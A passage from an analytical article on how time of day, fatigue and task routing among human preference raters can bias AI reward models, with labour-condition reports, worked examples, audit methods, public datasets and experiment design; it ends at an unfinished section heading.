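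The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail when errors resemble a real pattern. If many tired raters favour longer replies, their labels will be consistent with one another, so a filter of this kind would keep them and might discard the labels of rested raters who disagreed.

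## Work schedules that create or cancel a bias

A company decides when to release rating work and which raters receive it. If people compare replies differently at night, those decisions determine whether the difference is spread across the whole dataset or concentrated in one kind of prompt. Public information about these schedules is patchy. Reporters, unions and researchers have documented irregular hours and tight time limits, but mostly through interviews and small surveys.

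### Hours, quotas and pay

Some raters work fixed shifts for outsourcing firms. Sama, which labels images and evaluates AI models, has over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers. The company evidently runs night shifts, because a new policy exempts mothers from them for at least five months after maternity leave. Software sets daily targets based on the team's average performance. Workers described working unpaid overtime to meet targets or correct earlier tasks, and Sama has since agreed to count this as paid time. One image annotator said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff, so the project recruited through unions, worker groups and social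 media. The workers it reached may have been unhappier than average.

Other raters are contractors who log in when a platform has work. Scale AI told Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, that contributors to its Remotasks platform "choose when and how much they work" and earn a fee per task. But the supply of tasks may determine when they work. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an article from The Verge and New York Magazine in which workers celebrated when new tasks were announced at 7 p.m. One asked how long the work would last, so as to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, and the workers swapped tips on staying awake. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and describes queuing on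 a 24-hour Zoom call to speak to a reviewer.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes people with full-time jobs who train AI in their off-hours. Someone like this might log in at 20:00 after 13 hours awake, but would look fresh in a platform's log because they had just started the task. None of these accounts gives a figure for how common such hours are.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median of 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. This waiting complicates any study of breaks, since a 40-minute gap between labels could be lunch or time spent waiting for tasks.

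Hourly pay seems common in current advertisements. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, and the same job board listed 4,968 roles a day later, about 96% of them remote. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, far above the $15 in the survey, partly because many of the advertisements are for lawyers, doctors and other specialists.

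Hourly pay removes one reason to rush, but time limits can still make raters hurry. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a rater for Google's Gemini models whose limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. In the American survey, more than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives a typical output of 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, or just under two minutes each.

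Google disputes that its raters shape its models. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the company said their ratings help measure performance but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a shorter timer would distort Google's measurements of model performance rather than its training data.

Quotas can also affect who works at night. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* cites a former moderator in Kenya who said that even a small drop in output could affect bonuses and shift schedules. If a labelling company gave its slower raters the unpopular night shifts, its night labels would differ from its day labels even without fatigue.

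### Vendors and missing records

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that raters' errors may be correlated because a few vendors and platforms organise much of the work. Silva's research suggests a less concentrated market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work, and Amazon is linked to 18 of them. A single project could still depend on one supplier, and labels from two suppliers may come from the same people. The screenwriter worked on four platforms in three months, and the Microsoft system that collected the Bing scores connects to several outside vendors.

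Even the names of the vendors are often secret. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which human annotation services they had used to develop their models. The Nation (2025) reports that the number of Google's contractors isn't public, and that someone who has worked with the raters estimates there are up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten firms. Raters can't easily disclose this information themselves, because many have signed non-disclosure agreements. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes a campaign by Kenya's Data Labelers Association to end the strictest of these agreements.

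Preference datasets often include timestamps, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that records of breaks, workload and time on task are usually unavailable and detailed logs of who received which task are often missing. Public sources therefore can't show how long preference raters' shifts are for the leading commercial models, what share of labels comes from night work, or whether night raters see the same prompts as day raters. Whether the prompts are the same matters most for the three arrangements below.

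### Arrangements that tie the hour to the work

A vendor might send all prompts about self-harm, weapons or drugs to one evening team, because the work needs special training and can be distressing. Those prompts then have no daytime labels for comparison. If the team tends to prefer refusals, the reward model will learn to score refusals higher on those prompts. That preference might come from the hour, the training or the prompts themselves, since reading about suicide for three hours could also change how a rater judges the next reply.

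Comparing model versions at different hours can also make equally good versions appear to differ in quality. Suppose a developer tests two new versions against the same old model. Both match it in quality but write longer replies. Raters judge the first version in the morning with no lean towards length, and it wins 50% of the time. Raters judge the second overnight with a lean of b = 0.2 towards longer replies, and it wins 55%. The developer keeps the second version because of the overnight raters' lean. If the two new versions' replies were equally long and raters had compared them directly, the lean would have favoured neither.

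The risk is greater with single scores, where a general change in raters' generosity doesn't cancel out. Thomas and colleagues point out that an engineer could give a new version of Bing "a convenient head start" by having raters score the old one at 3:00 or 4:00 and the new one between noon and 15:00. Releasing work at the same local hour every day would help, but it wouldn't remove the differences between days of the week.

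In the third arrangement, people in one region label overnight so that a team elsewhere gets results during its working day. In December, 9:00 to 17:00 in San Francisco is 20:00 to 4:00 in Nairobi. If the same project also uses American raters during their day, a difference between the two groups could come from the hour, language, culture or training. Moving some randomly chosen Nairobi raters to daytime would separate the effect of the hour from the effects of the other three. Public evidence shows that some data labellers work night shifts and late evenings, but it doesn't show that companies routinely run preference projects this way.

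### A night shift and borderline prompts

Suppose night raters supply 30% of a project's labels, and one prompt in ten is borderline, such as a question about which common medicines are dangerous together. A careful parent might ask this, or someone in danger, so one reply answers directly and the other is more cautious. Day raters choose the cautious reply half the time and night raters 60% of the time. On all other prompts, the two groups agree.

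If software assigns prompts at random, night raters label 30% of the borderline ones, and the cautious reply's average share rises by 0.30 × 10, or 3 points. If night raters instead receive 80% of the borderline prompts, the share rises by 8 points. The next table applies the earlier formulas to the reward model and the language model trained on it. The last column assumes a fairly weak penalty (λ = 0.1) and a model that starts out giving both kinds of reply equally often.

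| Borderline prompts labelled at night | Raters choosing the cautious reply | Reward difference | Cautious replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% (random routing) | 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

Only the routing changes from row to row. The night raters are equally cautious in every row, and the company could keep the same staff and total number of night labels. A manager watching the project's overall figures would probably miss the change, because borderline prompts are a tenth of the total and the share of cautious choices across all prompts would rise by only 0.8 points in the third row.

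A gap of 10 points is large for an effect of fatigue alone. The controlled comparison of Swedish nurses was consistent with a shift of at most five points, and only the raw difference between morning and midnight was as large as 10. The gap is therefore more plausibly a difference between the people who work nights and those who work days, though the arithmetic is the same either way. There is also no evidence that night raters lean towards caution rather than away from it.

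The example also doesn't show which group is right. If the night team are trained safety specialists, the developer may be paying for their caution, and routing prompts to them would improve the labels. Routing is a problem when the developer doesn't know that the two groups differ.

### Changing who gets which comparison

Random routing is the most direct remedy in the example, but it only reduces the shift from 8 points to 3. It also sends specialist prompts to people without the training and spreads distressing material over the whole workforce. A compromise is to keep the specialist team but send a random tenth or so of its prompts to people who work at other times, which would reveal the shift but remove little of it.

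A developer who recorded the shift for each label can also correct the balance afterwards by giving the rarer daytime labels more weight. In the 80% case, weighting the labels back to 30% night and 70% day would restore the 53% average. But because so much weight would fall on a few daytime labels, 1,000 labels would provide only about as much information as 390 equally weighted ones. If night raters had labelled every borderline prompt, weighting could not help, because those prompts would have no daytime labels to weight.

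For comparisons between model versions, the simplest fix is to send all the versions' outputs to the same raters at the same time. The developer then has to wait until the last version is ready and can't reuse old labels for the baseline. Relabelling 10,000 baseline items would cost $13,000 at the $1.30 per human-labelled example given in *Human or Synthetic?*. Expert labels can cost far more. The tianpan.co blog gives a figure of $60,000 for 600 high-quality annotations, or $100 each.

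Overlap is cheaper, because two batches or shifts need to share only some of their items. If the labels were independent, about 400 shared comparisons would give a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two shifts, while detecting a 3-point difference would take more than ten times as many. Labeling the 400 comparisons a second time would cost around $520 at the lower price and $40,000 at the higher one.

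Overlap is also useful because the workforce can change between batches. Google ended its contract with the labelling company Appen in 2024. According to Silva, it also quickly announced that it would cut ties with Scale AI after Meta decided in 2025 to buy 49% of that company. Futurism reports that the data company Mercor dropped thousands of labellers and then took them back for a similar project. If a new vendor's raters live eight time zones from the old vendor's, the hour of labelling, the people and possibly the instructions change at once.

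### Changing how long people work

Capping session length would probably bring only a modest gain. If a break fully reset the drift of 1.09 points an hour in Bing's scores, cutting three-hour sessions to one hour would reduce the average rise from about 1.6 points to 0.5. Most of the rise would cancel anyway if raters compared two replies. Shorter sessions also mean more sessions, and the first label in each session influenced roughly the next ten. At 84 pages an hour, those ten labels are 4% of a three-hour session and 12% of a one-hour session.

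A cap also covers only the work done on one platform. Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) reports that Appen had limited its Google raters to 26 hours a week. That limit still allows two 13-hour days, and a rater who reaches it can log in to another platform. A rater earning $15 an hour would lose $75 a week if a cap cut five hours, so if the company didn't raise pay, raters might make up the hours elsewhere and label for another company while tired.

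The evidence on breaks comes mainly from the two studies of telephone nurses in Scotland and Sweden, which disagree. Neither study assigned breaks at random, so neither directly tested the effect of giving people more rest. Fairwork calls for at least one hour of breaks for every eight hours of work where national law sets no standard. If that hour is paid, it takes up an eighth of the paid time. Developers have good reasons to provide it for the workers' sake, but they shouldn't assume that it will remove a bias from the labels.

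Hourly pay isn't a complete remedy either, since Bing's raters already had it. Liu and colleagues analyse a third option, tying part of a rater's pay to quality checks. The company could pay a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve by observing quality directly. With ten times as many checked labels, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of ten under the steadily rising bonus, but by only a little more than three under the fixed one.

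The effect of such a bonus depends on how the labels are checked. Liu and colleagues favour checking raters for self-consistency, because preference labels often have no correct answer. This check should discourage careless clicking late in a shift, but a night rater who always chooses the cautious reply would pass it and collect the full bonus.

### Matching tasks to rested raters

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a 2025 master's thesis, tests a recommendation system that ranks the available raters by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and gives each item to someone near the top. The thesis compares this system with choosing raters by past accuracy alone, using five standard datasets that include wine quality, breast cancer diagnoses and handwritten digits. The system reduced labelling errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the accuracy of the trained models.

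However, the raters were all simulated, and the fatigue penalty was an assumption, which a second version of the simulation doubled to 4%. Because the simulation assumed that tiredness causes errors, a system with data on who is tired should make fewer of them. The results therefore can't confirm that tiredness affects real raters this way. The tasks also had correct answers, unlike many preference comparisons. A real version would need to measure mood and fatigue, which many workers would reasonably see as intrusive.

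If the system sends the hardest prompts to the most alert raters, those prompts will cluster at certain hours, which recreates the link between topic and shift. The company would have to keep assigning some items at random to find out whether the system was helping.

### AI judges

An AI judge with fixed settings doesn't get tired, and a developer can run it on every model version at once, so replacing human raters with one would remove any variation by hour from the new labels. The tianpan.co blog puts the cost at under a third of a cent per judgement.

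It wouldn't remove a bias that the judge had already learned. Suppose a developer trains a judge on the borderline labels from the 80% case, where raters chose the cautious reply 58% of the time. The judge will lean towards caution at every hour. If it always outputs the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, it could pick the cautious reply in every otherwise even pair, not just 58% of them. The bias would also be harder to trace, because the judge's labels would show no pattern over the day. An auditor would have to check when people made the original labels.

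Developers can introduce the same bias when they check an AI judge. According to the blog, agreement between AI judges and people is high on some datasets and poor on others, so each new use needs fresh human labels. If those labels come from the night team, a neutral judge will not seem cautious enough, and a developer who adjusts the judge's instructions to improve agreement will give it the team's bias toward caution.

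Some labels that developers buy as human may already come from AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. If raters used a chatbot mainly when they were tired, late labels might become more consistent rather than less, and a check based on agreement would miss the change.

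When AI judges do most of the labelling, a developer needs far fewer human labels and can schedule them carefully, with several shifts labelling the same items. But a small set is also easier to collect badly, because all of it can come from one shift. Four raters making 250 comparisons each could produce a 1,000-label check set in a single night.

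## Searching existing label logs for time and fatigue effects

A developer that suspects one shift supplied too many of its labels can start with its existing logs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this kind of audit for distress, and they specify in advance what would count for and against their hypothesis. Stable choices over time, after controls for topic, model version and guideline changes, would weaken it. Drift that remains after those controls and follows the raters' recent exposure to sensitive prompts would strengthen it. The same standard suits time of day and fatigue. Checking the logs takes little effort and can show whether there is a pattern to explain, though it can't prove that tiredness caused the pattern.

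### What the log has to contain

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Rater code, the same across batches | Comparing each rater with themselves |
| Time zone where the rater is | Converting server time to local hour |
| Time the comparison opened and time of the answer | Measuring speed, and telling a long comparison from a break |
| Item code | Comparing several raters' answers on the same pair |
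| Which reply was on the left | Separating a habit of picking one side from a taste for some kind of reply |
| Model version behind each reply | Allowing for changes in what raters read |
| Guideline version | Allowing for changes in their instructions |

Rater codes are less reliably available than timestamps, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Without rater codes, an analyst can still look for sudden changes on particular dates and for drift within a topic, but can't follow individual raters through a session.

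The analyst also needs the uncleaned log. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The Arena dataset in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* leaves out ties and very quick or very slow votes. This filtering is sensible for training data, but if tired raters rush or fail attention checks more often, it removes the labels that matter most to the audit.

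### Local hours and sessions

Converting server time to a rater's local hour requires a named time zone rather than a fixed offset. New York is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time in January and four in July, so a fixed offset would misplace about half the year's labels by an hour. Knowing a rater's country is enough to identify the time zone in Kenya, which has only one, but not in the United States, which has several.

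Sessions are harder to identify because most logs don't record when people stop for a rest. The usual method is to start a new session whenever the gap between two actions exceeds a cut-off. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, found similar clusters of activity in video games, web searches, page views and volunteer contributions, and recommended a cut-off of about an hour. By contrast, *What's in a Session* (2010) found no natural cut-off in its records of web browsing, where the number and length of sessions changed steadily with the cut-off.

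For Bing's raters, Thomas and colleagues used a one-hour break as the cut-off between sessions, and found that cut-offs from 30 minutes to several hours made little difference to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the drift in Bing's scores, but a one-hour cut-off counts an ordinary lunch break as work. Suppose a rater starts at 9:00, pauses from 11:00 to 11:20 and from 13:00 to 13:45, and works until 15:00. At 14:45, the rater is 5 hours and 45 minutes into a session under a one-hour cut-off, but only one hour in under a 30-minute cut-off. At 12:50, both cut-offs give 3 hours and 50 minutes, while a 10-minute cut-off gives an hour and a half.

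The right cut-off between work sessions depends on how people recover from fatigue. If short rests restore them, the analyst should restart the count after each break of 10 minutes or more. If only a night's sleep does, the count should run from the start of the day. It is best to try two or three cut-offs and report all the results. Opening times also matter, because an analyst who has only answer times can't tell a 12-minute comparison from a 10-minute break followed by a 2-minute comparison.

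### Outcomes chosen in advance

An analyst can test so many outcomes in a log that a few will vary with the hour by chance. The analyst should therefore write down which outcomes to test, and the direction in which each is expected to change, before looking at any of them.

| Outcome | What fatigue might do | What else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold items (comparisons with an agreed answer) | Lower it | Harder gold items late in a batch |
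| Agreement with other raters | Lower it | Closer pairs of replies |
| Left-hand choices | Raise them | Placement that isn't random |
| Ties | Raise them | Models of more equal quality |
| Seconds per comparison | Lower or raise them | Practice, or shorter replies |
| Runs of identical answers | Lengthen them | One answer becoming more common |
| Choice of longer, warmer or refusing replies | Shift it either way | New topics, models or guidelines |

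Gold accuracy is the most direct measure of sensitivity β, but it varies with things other than time. On Bing's platform, it fell by 0.3% for each additional kind of task a rater did in a day. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that switching tasks caused the fall, since inattentive people may switch more. A count of the rater's other tasks that day is still worth adding to the log.

Abdulmumin and colleagues treated five or more identical labels in a row as a conservative sign of careless work on Setswana tweets. Such runs are more informative for preference labels, because random placement makes the better reply equally likely to be on either side. An attentive rater's runs of "left" or "right" should therefore average two labels, and only one run in sixteen should reach five. A steady rise above those figures late in a session would be hard to attribute to the replies being compared.

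Length is easy to count, but warmth and refusal need a definition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest counting phrases that validate the user and have no "but" or "however" nearby, and noting how early in the reply the first validating sentence comes. They designed these measures for finished models, but an auditor can apply them to both replies in each pair.

### The regression

The main analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression with baselines for both raters and items. For a comparison i that rater j makes at local hour h, after T hours on task:

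log-odds(left) = α + u_j + s·m_i + k·T + p·sin(2πh/24) + q·cos(2πh/24) + Σ_f [γ_f + v_jf + c_f·T + a_f·sin(2πh/24) + d_f·cos(2πh/24)]·Δx_f

For each feature f, such as length or warmth, Δx_f is the feature's value in the left-hand reply minus its value in the right-hand one. Σ_f sums over all the features.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α and u_j | The average habit of picking the left-hand reply, and how far rater j departs from it |
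| k, p and q | Changes in that habit with time on task and local hour |
| γ_f and v_jf | The average weight raters give to feature f, and rater j's departure from it |
| c_f | The change in that weight with each hour on task |
| a_f and d_f | The daily rise and fall in that weight |
| m_i | Whatever makes one reply in pair i more appealing that the features miss |
| s | +1 if the pair's first listed reply is on the left, −1 if it is on the right |

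The regression uses sine and cosine terms because hours repeat each day. If hours were treated as plain numbers, 23:00 and 1:00 would be 22 hours apart instead of two. Together, the two terms form a smooth wave with one peak a day, and the data determine its height and timing. Modeling a mid-afternoon dip would need a second pair of terms with a 12-hour cycle. If everyone works from 9:00 to 17:00, the log covers only a third of the day, and the wave's shape at night is guesswork. If everyone also starts at the same time, the regression can't separate the effects of h and T.

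One feature should measure quality, for instance as the share of other raters who preferred each reply. The weight on this feature is then a rough measure of β, and its interaction with T shows whether sensitivity falls during a session. Estimating the item term m_i requires several labels on the same pair.

The main effects of time (k, p and q) measure only whether raters pick the left-hand reply more often at some hours, a habit that hardly affects a reward model when placement is random. A growing taste for long replies would appear instead in the interactions c_f, a_f and d_f, which describe the weight that a reward model learns from.

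*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) ran almost this analysis on public votes, using conversation length instead of time of day. It used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models, to test whether voters gave less weight to formatting after a longer exchange. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in conversations with one user message, and 7% higher odds in longer ones. Users choose whether to continue, so the difference may come from who continues or what they ask. Analyses of time on task have the same weakness whenever raters choose when to stop.

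Their results also show why an audit should measure several features together. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of a reply being preferred when it was the only formatting feature in the model, and 19% higher odds when four others were included. Adding length and language features lowered the figure to 11%. An audit that measured only length could conclude that labelers increasingly preferred long replies when they actually increasingly preferred bold headings and lists.

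### Reading the output

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose they come from 60 raters with varied start times. One unit of each feature is one standard deviation of the difference between replies, except for refusal, where one unit means that one reply refuses and the other doesn't.

| Term (invented data) | Estimate in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand position | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
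| Left-hand position × hours on task | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Quality | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Quality × hours on task | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Length × hours on task | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Length × sine of local hour | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Length × cosine of local hour | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Refusal × hours on task | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 |

After four hours, these raters pick the reply on the left 53% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal, up from 51%. This shift is the most precisely estimated change in the table but the least important. Their sensitivity to quality falls from 0.90 to 0.74, so they choose a reply that is one unit better 68% of the time instead of 71%.

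The result for length matters more. Raters choose the longer of two equally good replies 55% of the time at the start of a session and 60% of the time after four hours. If the average label comes two hours into a session, the reward model learns a weight on length about 0.10 higher than it would from fresh raters. With the weak penalty used in earlier examples (λ = 0.1), that difference would raise the share of longer replies in the trained model's output from 50% to 73%.

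Together, the two wave terms form a daily wave with a height of √(0.03² + 0.02²), or 0.036, and a peak at about 15:45. A wave of that height would move the share of longer replies only between 54% and 56% over the day. A joint test gives p = 0.21, so the wave could easily be noise, although the intervals would also allow one about twice as high.

Few pairs contain exactly one refusal, so the estimate in the refusal row is imprecise and does not show that there is no effect. The interval allows a 50% chance of choosing the refusal to fall as low as 44% or rise as high as 58% over four hours.

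### Checks against false positives

Even a clear time or fatigue pattern in the logs can come from how items reached the raters. One way to check is to run the regression with features of the prompt as the outcome, such as whether it concerns medicine or how close the two replies are in quality. After controls for rater, batch and guideline version, these features shouldn't vary with the hour or with time on task. Fatigue can't change the prompts themselves, so any remaining trend suggests that routing or raters' choice of items is responsible.

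Topic deserves particular attention because people weigh the same feature differently on different subjects. In the compar:IA votes, an extra standard deviation of bold text went with 64% higher odds of a response winning on questions about politics and 15% higher odds on questions about education. If politics made up 20% of a day shift's prompts and 60% of an evening shift's, with education making up the rest, the average advantage of bold text would rise from about 23% to 42% without any change in the raters. An analysis can account for this by letting the weight of each feature differ by topic. When Zilinskas and colleagues did this, the difference between short and long conversations hardly changed, so topic is an unlikely explanation for it.

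Large projects can use the overlapping-shift comparison from the Swedish nurse study. The analyst fits a separate weight on length for each half-hour of each date, so that c_f depends only on comparisons between raters who were at different points in their shifts during the same half-hour. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at once, such as a new batch or a model update, but it requires many raters working at the same time.

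Raters who stop working before long comparisons can produce a false trend in the log. To test for this, the analyst can check whether the length or topic of the next item predicts a break, and refit the model without the last few labels in each session. Raters can also be removed against their will. Bing's platform lets the people who commission work bar a rater, temporarily or permanently, for low agreement with gold items or with other raters. If tired raters lose access, those still working in the sixth hour will be the ones least affected by fatigue, and the effect estimated from the log will be too small.

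*Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (Singer, Ferrara and colleagues, 2016) addresses a similar problem in about 40 million Reddit comments. Longer sessions began with longer, more complex comments that drew more replies. Because only long sessions have late positions, a simple average by position would have hidden some of the decline within sessions. The researchers therefore included session length in their mixed-effects model and found that each further comment in a session was about 2% shorter and drew about 6% fewer replies.

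As another check, they shuffled the comments within each session, and the decline disappeared. The decline therefore can't come only from differences between sessions. It could still come from a change in the material, because shuffling would also erase a trend that arose when people left the harder threads until last. The study is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason.

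For local hour, a better shuffle keeps each session intact and swaps start times among the same rater's sessions. If the wave in the real log is no higher than those in 1,000 shuffled copies, the log provides no evidence for it. Keeping sessions intact also guards against counting a hundred labels from one bad night as independent evidence.

The last correction is for the number of tests. Testing five time terms on each of eight outcomes takes 40 tests, which would produce two false positives on average at the 0.05 level. Zilinskas and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 2 × 0.05/40 and so on, accepting everything up to the last one that passes. When they tested ten interactions between formatting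 features, two had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but none of the ten was significant after the correction.

Even with this correction, almost any difference is statistically significant in a very large log. With 137,113 votes, those ten interactions together improved the model's fit significantly (p < 0.001) but didn't improve its predictions of votes. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand how large a shift would matter.

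### Public datasets with usable times

Several public preference datasets contain some of the necessary fields, but none would support the full regression. Nobody appears to have analysed any of them by the rater's local hour.

| Dataset | Size | Time recorded | Rater code | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 33,000 conversations | Yes | Yes | No time zone |
| Arena 140K, 2025 | 140,000 votes | Not among the main listed fields | Session code only | Later votes inherit earlier text |
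| compar:IA, July 2026 | 137,293 decisive votes in French | Yes | No | One voter looks like another |
| PRISM, 2024 | 8,011 conversations | End and duration of a survey | Yes | Few ratings per person |
| Setswana tweets, 2026 | About 10,700 labels | Yes | Yes | Three raters, and no preferences |

The oldest log is the most promising. LMSYS (2023), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, released votes from April to June 2023 with an anonymised user code, a timestamp and the language of the conversation. An analyst could compare the same person's votes at different hours. The language gives a rough time zone for someone writing in Japanese, but not for someone writing in English.

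In the larger Arena release, a trend in votes over a session can't be attributed to the voter's fatigue, because the conversation being judged also changes. LMArena (2025) numbers the votes within each session, up to 118. After each vote, the winning reply becomes part of the conversation that two new models must continue. All of Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. For two Gemini models, the drop was smaller when the preceding reply also came from a Gemini model, so at least part of the change seems to come from the inherited text. Item effects can't be estimated either, because prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page.

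The compar:IA votes come mostly from French speakers, so Paris time is a reasonable guess at local hour. The release is large enough that, if the votes were independent and evenly spread over the day, an analyst could estimate the daily cycle in preference for bold text to within about 0.03 in log-odds. But it has no user or session identifiers, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the same people's preferences changed over the day or different people voted at different hours. Different people probably do vote at different hours. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report wide use in schools and universities, and expected over 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme, so votes at 10:00 on a Tuesday may come largely from classrooms.

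Zilinskas and colleagues came closest to checking for time effects when they recalculated their uncertainty by resampling whole weeks of votes, and their main results held. This method accounts for changes in the voters and models from week to week, but it would not detect a difference between morning and evening, because that difference would be present in every week.

PRISM includes pseudonymous rater codes and countries of recruitment, and its codebook lists the end time and duration of a survey, including some extreme durations. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated an average of 14 models each, which is too few to show how fatigue affected any one person. They also waited up to 30 seconds for models to reply, so elapsed time would be a poor measure of reading speed.

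The Setswana data are the best to practise on because they include exact times and rater identities, and South Africa has one time zone and no clock changes. Labels from three students can't show how raters in general behave, but an analyst could use them to test the session rules and the shuffles before requesting a company's logs.

### Privacy and the use of logs against workers

The fields that an audit needs can also identify people, which is partly why the compar:IA data lacks user codes. The compar:IA team collects no names or accounts, only short-term session codes. It also withholds a whole conversation when its software detects personal data, which removes about 5% of conversations. Termignon and colleagues accept this loss because it lowers the risk of identifying users and makes it easier to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

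Paid raters have less protection, because a pseudonym hides little from the vendor that pays them. Timestamps alone can reveal personal details. Abdulmumin and colleagues compared their raters' working dates with the university calendar and found that two of the three finished the day before a pre-exam pause in campus activities. That detail is harmless, but similar records could show when someone prays, sleeps badly or works a second job.

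An auditor rarely needs the exact time. The vendor can calculate the local hour, the minutes since the last break and the position in the session, then delete the original timestamps and replace the rater codes with new random ones. Rounding to the nearest hour barely affects the estimate of the daily wave. The same-moment comparison needs half-hour blocks, so the vendor could run it in-house and release only the estimates.

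The more serious risk is that a company uses the results to manage individuals. Liu and colleagues study raters' self-consistency partly to link it to pay, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* would assign work to raters predicted to be in a better mood and less tired. That thesis draws on research that fits a 24-hour sine curve to people's mood, the same kind of curve the regression uses. A company that fitted the curve to each rater would have a score for deciding who gets paid work at 22:00.

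The evidence would seldom justify that. If a company tested 200 raters separately for declining accuracy and none had truly declined, the tests would flag about ten at the 0.05 level. A real decline might also come from the items the company assigned. And raters who learn that slow evening answers cost them money may hide their breaks by leaving a comparison open, which would spoil the log for later audits.

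Thomas and colleagues point out that people who commission labels know their own tasks so well that they may set unreasonable thresholds for raters. They suggest training raters or asking them for feedback, which may reveal that the task is badly designed. A company could report estimates of time effects only for groups of, say, 20 or more raters, and keep them out of decisions on pay and dismissal. It can shorten shifts or mix up the order of prompts for everyone without knowing whose labels drifted.

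## Experiments that separate fatigue from everything else

A developer can use existing logs to see that labels change with the hour, but not to learn what the same rater would have chosen on the same pair at another time. That requires randomly assigning what raters see and when they work. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on preference labels. The closest precedents are two studies of moral choice in which the same people answered the same questions repeatedly over several days.

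### Random items at random hours

The developer first generates every pair of replies with fixed model versions and writes one set of instructions. Software then assigns pairs at random to each rater and time slot. Raters can't skip a pair, and they must finish the current one before taking a break. This keeps long comparisons from collecting at the start of the next session. Every hour then gets the same mix of material, apart from chance differences.

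Start times also need to be randomized. Suppose a rater works six-hour shifts, and software randomly picks each day's start time from 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00. The table shows how many hours into the shift the rater is at four times of day.

| Local hour | Start at 8:00 | Start at 12:00 | Start at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | – | – |
| 13:00 | 5 | 1 | – |
| 17:00 | – | 5 | 1 |
| 21:00 | – | – | 5 |

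When a rater's shifts start at 8:00, 12:00 or 16:00 on different days, the rater may be one hour or five hours into a shift at 13:00, so time of day can't explain a difference between those labels. Comparing labels made one hour into each shift, at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00, holds time on task constant. Andersson and colleagues relied on a similar overlap, since their nurses worked both morning and afternoon shifts, but those shifts followed ordinary rosters and were not randomly assigned.

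Staggering shift starts doesn't separate the effect of local hour from that of time awake. A rater who gets up at 7:00 has been awake for six hours at 13:00 no matter when the shift began, and may sleep later before a 16:00 start. The developer can ask raters when they woke, but fully separating the two effects would take a schedule like the 43-hour "days" used in sleep laboratories. A labelling company employs people with ordinary sleep, so it probably only needs to know the combined effect.

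Software can also randomise when breaks happen. If the break comes after two hours on some days and three on others, then two and three-quarter hours into the shift the rater has sometimes just returned from a break and sometimes not had one yet.

Dropouts can undo the randomisation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Only 404 of those completed at least three of the five sessions. Such losses could hide fatigue, as in a cleaned log, so the main analysis should keep labels from raters who failed checks and count each rater under their randomly assigned schedule, even if they worked different hours.

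### The same pair on two occasions

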